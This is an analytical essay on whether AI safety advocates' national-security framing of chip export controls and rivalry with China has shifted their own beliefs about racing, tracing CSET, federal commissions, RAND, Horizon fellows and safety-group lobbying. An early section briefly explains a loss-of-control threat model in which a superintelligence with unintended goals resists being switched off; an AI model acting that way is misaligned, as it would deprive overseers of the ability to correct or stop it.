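# National-security arguments in AI safety advocacy and their effect on advocates' own beliefs about racing China

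## The advocates, the argument and what would count as a changed belief

AI safety advocates are people and groups who work on policy mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. In Washington, some of them have made their case in terms of national security, especially competition with China. Safety and security concerns overlap most often in policy on computer chips. Since October 2022, the US government has imposed export controls, or legal limits, on the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. People defend these controls for quite different reasons.

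Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has given two arguments for export controls. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the best American models at lower cost, he defended the controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". The next month he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that the controls could create a margin for safety work. If America were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. He added that the plan "may be futile".

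Amodei defends the same chip rule in the essay and the interview, first as a way to keep America ahead and then as a way to gain time in which America could slow down. The two reasons are compatible, and in the interview he also wanted the United States ahead. He also runs a company that competes with Chinese developers. Neither statement shows how much each reason matters to him, and the same is true of other advocates who have used the China argument, some of them partly because it gets people to listen. Public statements are poor evidence of whether making that argument has changed what advocates privately believe about racing (speeding up one's own AI development to reach a decisive capability before a rival).

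### What the advocates fear, and why they talk about China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) lists the main dangers as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe how loss of control could come about. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards. Even without being hostile, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could not achieve its goal, whatever that was, once it was off.

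Estimates of the danger vary widely. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% in a post. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces that post. People who put the risk this high often favour pacing, the deliberate limiting of the speed of frontier AI development, alone or by agreement. Amodei calls for pacing in his essay.

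Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even a senator who does so may worry about China, which Congress takes seriously as a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and describes Democrats defending guardrails by arguing that good ones promote American leadership. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

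Chip controls have support in both parties. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump over China as he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In December the Republican senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass export-control legislation in the annual defence bill. Voters also lean towards controls. In a survey reported in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), 57% supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them.

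National-security framing means presenting an AI policy as a way to protect the country against a rival, here chiefly China. Both safety advocates and AI companies use it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that companies cite China when they argue against regulation, for instance of their use of copyrighted material. So an advocate who tells a congressional office that China must not win is supplying a premise that others can use to argue for the opposite policy.

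### Four propositions inside one label

"Hawkish on AI" runs together four propositions that a person can accept or reject separately:

1. China is racing for superintelligence.
2. A Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control of AI.
3. The United States should slow China down.
4. The United States should speed itself up.

China hawks in the ordinary sense, people who favour confronting or containing China over accommodating it, may well accept all of them, but safety advocates need not.

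Whether China is racing depends on its conduct and intentions. "China" can mean the Party leadership or a handful of companies, and the answer may differ between them.

How bad a Chinese lead in AI would be depends on how much power a lead gives its holder. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could gain lasting dominance over all rivals. According to Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014 for superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a disagreement over whether the first builder of superintelligence would keep control of it. Adherents of what the paper calls the dominance doctrine expect the builder to keep control and so overpower everyone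 else, while adherents of the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of progress but think the builder would lose control.

For someone convinced that advanced AI would cause human extinction, it hardly matters which country builds it. Someone who thinks control is likely but far from assured can reasonably consider permanent authoritarian rule as serious a risk as loss of control, and many thoughtful people hold roughly that view of control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. How people rank these risks has practical consequences. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn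 that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

Slowing China and speeding up the United States would both widen the American lead, so they are easy to confuse, but they have opposite effects on the time available for safety work. In Amodei's example, America starts two years ahead, spends six months on safety and is still eighteen months ahead. Tighter export controls widen the lead it can use in this way. A faster American programme does too, but it also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner.

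Many people accept controls on China without wanting America to speed up its own AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that after DeepSeek's success, several analysts argued for curbing China's efforts through measures such as export controls, rather than for accelerating America's. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project goes further and argues for slowing frontier development to reduce existential risk. It says that restraining American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would then have less capable American models to draw on. Anyone who is persuaded by this and wants to slow China therefore has a reason to slow America as well.

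The reverse combination also exists. The Trump administration promises to win the AI race but, as Rendall and colleagues note, has let the American chip designer Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, is a harder case because he wanted speed partly for the sake of safety. In 2024 he argued that the United States should compete fiercely for a healthy lead, then "cash in" parts of it on extra safety work when AI began to improve itself. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes Washington would be willing to use its lead that way and China would not strike first. Mateusz adds that the case for racing assumes that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that it would be good for America to have it, and that America could get it soon enough. Writers usually leave these assumptions unstated. Racing would also have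 to remain the best policy after China reacted to it.

Support for export controls is therefore weak evidence of a changed belief, since an advocate can favour them for the original reasons. A shift from wanting everybody to go slower to wanting the United States to go faster would be much stronger evidence. The next strongest would be a new view of how bad a Chinese lead would be, because that belief makes racing look worth its risks. Either change has to be in what the person privately thinks, because the possibility at issue is belief drift, a gradual change in private belief not explained by new evidence about the question.

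### Five explanations for hawkish words

Suppose an advocate who once urged joint safety work with China now talks about beating it. The advocate may be speaking tactically, choosing words to suit the audience without changing their beliefs. Or the advocate may have been changed by self-persuasion, which means believing a position more strongly because one has argued for it or is about to. Psychologists have several theories of why this happens.

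New colleagues could also change an advocate's beliefs. Someone who leaves a research group for a congressional office or a defence think tank spends the day among people who take rivalry with China as their starting point. Disagreeing with them makes the job harder, even for staff who never make the national-security argument in public.

Selection can make an organisation more hawkish without anyone changing their mind. If two of an organisation's ten members are hawks, and new hawks replace three of the others, the hawkish share rises from 20% to 50%.

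Finally, the advocate may have learned something. Chinese models got better, Chinese executives said new things, and a sensible person revised an opinion. (Some advocates may have held the China view sincerely from the start, in which case there is no change to explain.)

| Explanation | What would favour it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical speech | Private notes and conversations keep the old view; the hawkish words come and go with the audience | The person acts on the new view at some cost, with no audience to win |
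| Self-persuasion | Private views move after the arguing begins, and furthest in those who argued most | Colleagues who never made the case moved just as far |
| Pressure from new colleagues | Views move after a change of workplace, including in staff who never argue publicly, and drift back after they leave | People who made the argument from outside that milieu moved equally |
| Selection | The group's average moves while each member's answers stay put | The same individuals give different answers at two dates |
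| Updating on evidence | Views move soon after identifiable news, also among informed people with nothing to gain, and move back when the news does | Views moved before the evidence did, or only ever in one direction |

Real cases will rarely be this clear. A move to Washington usually brings new colleagues and a new duty to argue at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. It is therefore more useful to compare people in the same office who do and do not make the public case. Advocates can also keep using hawkish arguments that are no longer useful, without believing them. An advocate who has told ten committee offices that China must not win will find it awkward to tell the eleventh something else. Scholars use the term rhetorical entrapment for cases where people are bound by their public statements, whether or not they believe them.

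Of the five, updating is the hardest to distinguish from self-persuasion by asking people, because those who have talked themselves into a view will sincerely cite evidence for it. Dates are more useful than people's own accounts for telling the two apart.

### Whether China is racing for superintelligence

Changing a belief is reasonable only if the evidence has changed. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI beyond that level.

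The sceptics have mostly looked at the Chinese state. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and that its top leaders had not yet made AGI a national target. They saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The government was putting its effort into getting AI used. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, described a government preoccupied with control and adoption, which aimed to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. Rendall and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

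Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and robotics, partly because American export controls and tighter finances leave them short of computing power. This somewhat weakens the sceptics' inference, because a country that wanted to race but lacked the chips might look much like one that did not want to race.

Those who think the race is real can point to Chinese companies. Brookings names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to the general lack of interest in AGI, and Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Wu had made AGI Alibaba's primary objective. In 2026 Chinese developers began to talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo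 Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, told a state-backed technology forum in March that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend of the coming year. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". The analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* treat the race as real and dangerous to everyone.

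Despite China's ambitions, ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the country as "not close" to automating AI research. Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That same November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, which suggests that some people near the leadership do think about superintelligence. But the warning doesn't show that China is racing to build it, and days later Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work on joint guardrails.

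The evidence that China is racing toward AGI grew stronger between 2024 and 2026, more for Chinese companies than for the Chinese state. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose criticism Mateusz reports, pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage. An advocate who accepted the race claim at that point was going beyond the public evidence. By 2026 there was considerably more evidence for the claim, though none of it settles whether the United States should speed up. Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. In that case, advocates who spread the claim would have helped produce the evidence that later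 seemed to confirm it.

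## How the case for AI safety came to be put in terms of China

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a $55 million grant to launch a think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation that focuses on global catastrophic risks and gets money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. CSET's job was to advise the American government on security and new technology, starting with AI.

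*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the think tank. The foundation filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and criticised security officials as "overly focused on technological superiority". It took the point from Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, who had argued that superiority is not the same as security. A country can be far ahead and still suffer accidents, or end up in an arms race in which each side has reason to strike first. Open Philanthropy feared that a "single-minded pursuit" of superiority would make those dangers much worse. The think tank became one of the main links between AI safety money and the national-security world, but the foundation's original reasons for funding it were close to an argument against racing.

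### A think tank that officials would trust

CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, had run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy asked leaders in defence, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that they found him credible. His founding team included a former CIA officer who had led analysis of Chinese science, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had lived in Beijing while studying Chinese AI.

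Open Philanthropy also listed what might go wrong. CSET's advice might come too early to be useful, its work might attract harmful regulation, or Matheny might leave. Open Philanthropy did not list the possibility that CSET's staff, working every day with officials who cared about superiority, would come to care about it in the same way.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the grant in neutral terms but linked to the full explanation, so the original reason was public. But a congressional aide was far more likely to come across CSET's own publications. One CSET brief proposed ways for the United States and its allies to secure their advantage in chips "in the long term" and use it to promote beneficial uses of AI. The brief treated superiority as an asset to protect, whereas the grant page had treated the pursuit of it as a hazard. The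 two positions are compatible if a country uses its lead to be careful, as Amodei later proposed, but they give readers very different ideas of what to worry about.

Open Philanthropy remained the main funder as the centre grew. CSET put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Matheny was one of its fifteen members. When the commission published interim findings in 2019, Schmidt promised that "the final report will say how we will win this competition", according to TechNode's *US should extend export ban, bump AI spending* (2019).

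In its *Final Report* of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commission wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead in chips and to slow China down by working with allies to control exports of chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the government to speed up American progress by doubling its non-defence spending on AI research every year, until it reached $32 billion in 2026. In a companion chapter, *Technology Protection*, the commission stated that controls "will not supplant investment and innovation".

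Human rights and democracy were also part of the argument. A commission official told Reuters that China was pushing authoritarianism around the world and that "it boils down to semiconductors", according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. But the commissioners thought America could compete without ending joint research or all trade in technology, Klein reported in the South China Morning Post. They also proposed talks with rivals about AI's effect on crisis stability.

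The executive summary discusses AI systems that fail, mainly as an obstacle to adoption. If systems often don't work as designed, the commissioners wrote, "leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them". They did not mention extinction or loss of control. This omission does not show that Matheny kept quiet for tactical reasons, even though Open Philanthropy had described him as unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. Fifteen people signed the report, several of them from large technology companies, and it contains what all of them could accept.

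### The chip controls of October 2022

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave the clearest statement of the new chip policy three weeks before it took effect, in a speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project, which carries on the commission's work. He said America used to try to stay "only a couple of generations ahead", but in advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He talked about economic growth, military modernisation and a competitor determined to overtake the United States, but did not mention catastrophic accidents or AI that escapes human control.

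On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the rules and gave narrower reasons. It said in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) that China was using advanced chips to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Six days later, at a public briefing, the bureau explained the same rules using Sullivan's phrase about the largest possible lead, as the law firm Arnold & Porter records in *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022).

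So the bureau described the aim of the same policy in two different ways within a week. Keeping the largest possible lead requires controls on nearly everything, not just on dangerous uses such as weapons and surveillance. But the bureau may not have been tailoring its words to each audience. The law lets it restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and its formal announcement gave only reasons of that kind. An official who privately worried about superintelligence would have had little reason to say so in a press release about export licences.

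### Did longtermists drive the controls?

In 2023 and 2024 the socialist magazine Jacobin argued that safety advocates had done much more than adapt to Washington's hostility towards China. It criticised longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority, and effective altruism, a movement to do the most good possible with limited resources, which includes many longtermists. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in the 2022 decision to impose export controls. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, arguing that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed by" CSET, because senior White House figures who had worked there had long wanted to use export rules to hold back Chinese AI.

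Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites WIRED reporting that traced the key work on the controls to several people whose careers had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. They included Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Matheny, who had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) at Oxford. Transformer also names CSET and the research organisation RAND among the groups that shaped the administration's thinking, and notes that Open Philanthropy funded both.

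Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also supports the Tarbell Center, where the article's author is a resident journalist. These ties make its account of the foundation's influence more believable, because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that influence. The article also draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading sceptic of the claim that China is racing towards AGI, so the article does not independently support his view.

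The administration had many other reasons to restrict chips. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he had believed "from the beginning" that competition between the US and China was a defining feature of modern geopolitics. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes export controls as one part of a wider China strategy that included industrial policy and work with allies and built on earlier efforts. The first Trump administration had already restricted China's access to the most advanced chipmaking machines. According to Reuters, the commission's two-generation rule would only have made a longstanding regulatory practice official policy. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that both parties in Congress welcomed the 2022 controls and that Republicans wanted more. So many politicians would probably have worried about Chinese technology without longtermists' urging.

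Effective altruists disagreed about the policy. A week after the announcement, poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, asked on an effective altruist forum how the rules would affect existential risk, and was surprised by how strong they were. One commenter, aogara, thought they would slow Chinese AI by a few years but would also raise the chance of war and deprive America of its leverage over Chinese safety standards. Another, Geoffrey Miller, suggested that telling China it was in an arms race was a great way to make it invest more. Charles He thought it very unlikely that fear of transformative AI had even partly motivated the government. A few officials could still have acted on longtermist motives without saying so on a forum, but the movement had no agreed position on chips for them to carry out.

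CSET's defenders can also point to its early research, some of which suggested that claims about Chinese AI were exaggerated. In December 2019 its analysts Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold estimated China's public spending on AI research and found that it was probably lower than many Americans thought. This is a good answer to the charge that CSET simply spread alarm, but a weaker one to the charge about controls, because someone who thinks China is behind may still want to keep it there.

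People with ties to CSET probably had more influence on how the controls worked than on whether there would be any, since the demand for a tougher policy came from many sources. Another commenter on the forum, Wei Dai, was impressed that someone had "actually thought through" how to hurt China's chip industry while limiting the damage elsewhere. Designing such controls required specialists, and CSET had trained and employed some of them.

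Transformer attributes Biden's strategy partly to fear of AGI, but says that key officials grew more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the month after the export controls. Concern about catastrophic risk may therefore explain the later tightening of the controls better than the original decision to impose them.

### RAND and the Horizon fellows

Matheny became head of RAND, and in 2023 he testified before two Senate committees. In March, he told the homeland security committee that AI threats were a national security problem because private companies were developing the technology faster than the government could adapt (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). In April, he told an armed services subcommittee that the use of AI to make "new cyber weapons and bioweapons for which we don't have reliable defenses"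 kept him up at night (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). He thought an attacker would most likely use models stolen from the United States or built with American chips.

That second answer links catastrophic risk to export controls in two sentences. Safety advocates had long worried about the danger it describes, and a defence committee can act on the remedy it points to, which is keeping American models and chips out of hostile hands. That remedy fits loss of control much less well, because an AI system can escape its developers even if nobody steals it.

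Matheny was more direct about RAND's influence at an internal meeting in October 2023, where he said its analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The Examiner's main subject is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in government offices and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and another Moskovitz organisation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Two of its senior staff had come from CSET, and Matheny once sat on its advisory board. Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, as well as fellows in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce.

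One fellow worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Horizon's profile, he studied export controls "and their ability to mitigate converged AI and bio risks". So at least one person in the bureau was examining chip controls as protection against catastrophe, a reason the bureau had left out of its 2022 announcement. The profile doesn't show that his research changed any rule.

Another fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025 to give American customers priority in buying the most advanced chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write it. Horizon says that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices decide what fellows do. A source close to the institute said the fellows' views on export controls and effective altruism varied, and some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic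 arguments about AI. The money and the placements are well documented, but there is little evidence that they changed particular laws.

### Safety groups and the chip bills of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 safety groups were arguing for chip legislation in their own names. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund published *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* in September 2025 and formally endorsed the bill in March 2026. The bill would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced AI chips are. The Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which is best known for its one-sentence statement in May 2023 that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority.

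The endorsement instead emphasizes national security, Chinese military power and human rights. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, smugglers diverted an estimated 140,000 advanced chips to China in 2024, where they powered "everything from PLA missile simulations to Uyghur surveillance systems" (the PLA is China's army). The endorsement does not mention extinction or loss of control, although governments could one day use chips' locations to check that nobody was breaking an agreement to slow down. An advocate could support the bill for that reason alone and never mention it to Congress.

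Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns on AI policy more broadly, backed the same bill and several others. These included the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict the flow of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would stop China from getting chipmaking equipment through foreign suppliers. When the three measures entered the Senate's draft defence bill in July 2026, the group's president, Brad Carson, said that American leadership was "at risk if we allow competitors like China" to get the best chips. Rocco presented the bills as protection for "America's competitive edge in AI" in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*. A news report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) called their inclusion "a big win for China hawks".

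Americans for Responsible Innovation also chose its allies carefully. Its *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* lists Carson, with his former posts in the Army and the Defense Department, alongside Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and other former security officials. In a joint letter with the conservative think tank American Compass, the group made an economic case and urged senators to "serve American buyers first", as it reported in *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA*.

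Yet the same organisation applauded reports that Washington and Beijing would begin talks on AI safety, and published a poll which found that Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI. Both items appear on its news page near *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a release about another bill it had endorsed. These positions are consistent, because a government can restrict a rival's chips and still negotiate with it, as the United States did when it limited Soviet access to technology while negotiating over nuclear arms. But a senator who read only the releases about chips would think the group were ordinary China hawks.

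The safety groups' endorsements are the best evidence of strategic framing among the documents from these years. The Center for AI Safety gave the public one reason to worry about AI, and its lobbying arm gave Congress others. This was not necessarily dishonest, because lobbyists normally lead with the reason that matters most to the person they are lobbying, and the chip smuggling was real.

### Companies and investors with the same argument

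Others talked about a race with China earlier and more loudly than safety advocates did. In 2018, when senators were considering tighter rules after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned them about Chinese competitors, and Transformer describes many companies and investors who have since done much the same. Jacobin had changed its emphasis by August 2026, when its *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) accused Silicon Valley of using fear of China to fend off regulation.

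Safety advocates and companies both use the China argument, but usually to support different policies. Safety advocates use it to stop American companies from selling certain products, while most companies use it to stop the government from restricting them. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, has argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

Anthropic does not fit neatly into either camp. It has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, and it also campaigns for chip controls and warns of catastrophe. Chhabra, its head of national security policy, previously coordinated Biden's technology strategy towards China. In a 2026 interview, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, he put the American lead at six to nine months. He thought it could be closer to eighteen if Chinese developers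 stopped training their models on the outputs of American ones. He valued the lead because superior cyber capabilities matter for national security. In his answer on the gap, he did not mention Amodei's other reason, that a lead gives time to make AI safe, although both men work at Anthropic and defend the same controls. Chhabra had worked on competition with China before he joined an AI company, and he may simply have been giving his own reason.

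### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In English, "safety" usually means protection from any harm, including accidents, while "security" suggests an attacker. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the institute would focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Its remit no longer included bias or freedom of speech.

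The Center for AI Policy, an American safety group, attributed this shift in vocabulary to governments coming to see AI as a form of national power, and to some people stretching "AI safety" to cover things like emotional harm, which divided the American parties. The center objected that a focus on attackers leaves out systems that go wrong by themselves, and compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is". But it told American policymakers that copying the new name would be fine, provided their own institute kept working on both kinds of risk.

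The British institute kept working on misaligned AI after its name changed. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend. A new name does not always mean a change in the work, and staff can sometimes protect unpopular work by giving it a more popular label.

Anyone can use the label, however. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* describes a 2026 bill that would "identify and mitigate AI-related risks" while supporting innovation. The bill's listed supporters include the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that represents companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft and has resisted tighter export controls.

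The change also suited the politics of the time. Kuntz (2024), in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?*, observed that China hawks gained influence in Washington just as AI was advancing quickly, and that to nearly everyone there the risk of losing to China seemed to outweigh every other risk. In that climate, advocates were more likely to hold officials' attention by talking about "security" than about "safety".

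### What the documents can show about belief

Dated documents show who gave which reason, when, and to whom. Open Philanthropy's grant page is especially useful because it is early and detailed. To test whether the foundation or its grantees have since become more favorable to racing, readers can compare their later words with what the foundation wrote in 2019. So far, the comparison shows a large change in emphasis. In much of what grantees and their allies told Washington, appeals to protect American leadership replaced warnings about the pursuit of superiority.

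But these are mostly institutional statements, written by several people for a purpose. CSET's staff in 2022 had not written the foundation's grant page, and nobody at CSET had to agree with every line of it. A release about chip smuggling wouldn't include its author's views on superintelligence. It would probably read the same whether the advocate had privately come to believe in racing or still wanted everybody to slow down.

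Private remarks are more revealing, but the few that have become public are about other things. At RAND's internal meeting, Matheny was making a claim about influence to colleagues whose work he was praising. He did not say whether he wanted the controls so that America could go faster or so that it would have room to go slower.

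## What the China argument gained in Washington and how listeners took it

People who lobby in Washington tend to think that talking about China works. In Transformer, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, called it an "open secret" that if you attach the word China to anything, "you can get it done". Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start saying "we need to beat the Chinese". It also quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who reasons that experienced lobbyists talk about China so much because they see it working.

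This is fairly weak evidence. Andreessen invests in AI companies and is describing his own success, and lobbyists may copy one another's arguments without knowing whether they work. Andreessen was also trying to prevent regulation, while safety advocates wanted some. Preventing a law only requires Congress to do nothing, so an argument that achieves that may not be strong enough to pass one.

### What safety advocates got

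The China argument plausibly helped safety advocates get meetings with officials, government jobs for people who shared their concerns, and the chip controls, but it is hard to say how much. Jason Matheny's background in intelligence would probably have got him a hearing from senators whatever he emphasised, and the chip controls had plenty of other supporters. Measuring the argument's effect would require similar advocates to take different arguments to the same offices, which rarely happens in lobbying.

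President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest thing to a binding federal safety rule. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. National security therefore gave safety advocates a source of legal authority as well as a way to get attention.

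President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the model showed Trump was right to revoke it, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". The administration was defending the repeal of a safety measure with the argument about China that advocates had used to win support for their own measures.

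Congress did not fill the gap. Before Trump returned to office, House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republicans would not support any meaningful AI regulation, to preserve American technological dominance, according to Responsible Statecraft. Chip controls limit what Nvidia can sell, but they do not require developers to test their models or to stop training one that looks dangerous. Advocates made more progress with policies to restrain China than with policies to restrain American developers. The national-security framing may not be the reason, since Congress struggles to pass technology laws of any kind.

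Even the chip controls became harder to defend in terms of a race with China, because some of Trump's advisers kept the idea of a race but changed what counted as winning. Biden's officials had feared that whoever built AGI first might gain lasting dominance. Transformer reports that several of Trump's advisers doubted AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that had been "effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips abroad serves that goal.

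### The commission that recommended a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent Congress a proposal based on the race argument. The first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The commission wanted the government to offer multiyear contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. All twelve members voted for the report, after six hearings with 59 witnesses on subjects ranging from AI to consumer products.

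Most safety advocates did not want a wartime effort to build AGI. They had spent years arguing that AGI might arrive soon and would be enormously powerful, and that nobody knew how to control it. The commission accepted that AGI was worth such an effort but, as Garrison Lovely objected in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, offered no plan for controlling it. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages that recommended building it. Yet commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

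No one has shown that safety advocates caused the recommendation. The best-known possible link is Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay calling for a fierce American effort appeared five months earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) credits him with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project into the mainstream, but adds that people in Silicon Valley had been discussing it for years. In 2017, according to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

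The commission also had its own reasons. Congress created it in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security, so its members had little need for safety advocates to persuade them that China was a rival. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military.

The mistakes that Obsolete lists are also weak evidence that no AI safety researcher helped write the passage, since one would probably have caught them. The commission's report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a "model". In a single sentence, it defines AGI both as AI that is as good as people and as AI that surpasses the best of them. The commissioners could still have been influenced more loosely, by essays and conversations they half remembered. A staff email or a commissioner's own account could establish such a link.

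### California's SB 1047 and the fight over state laws

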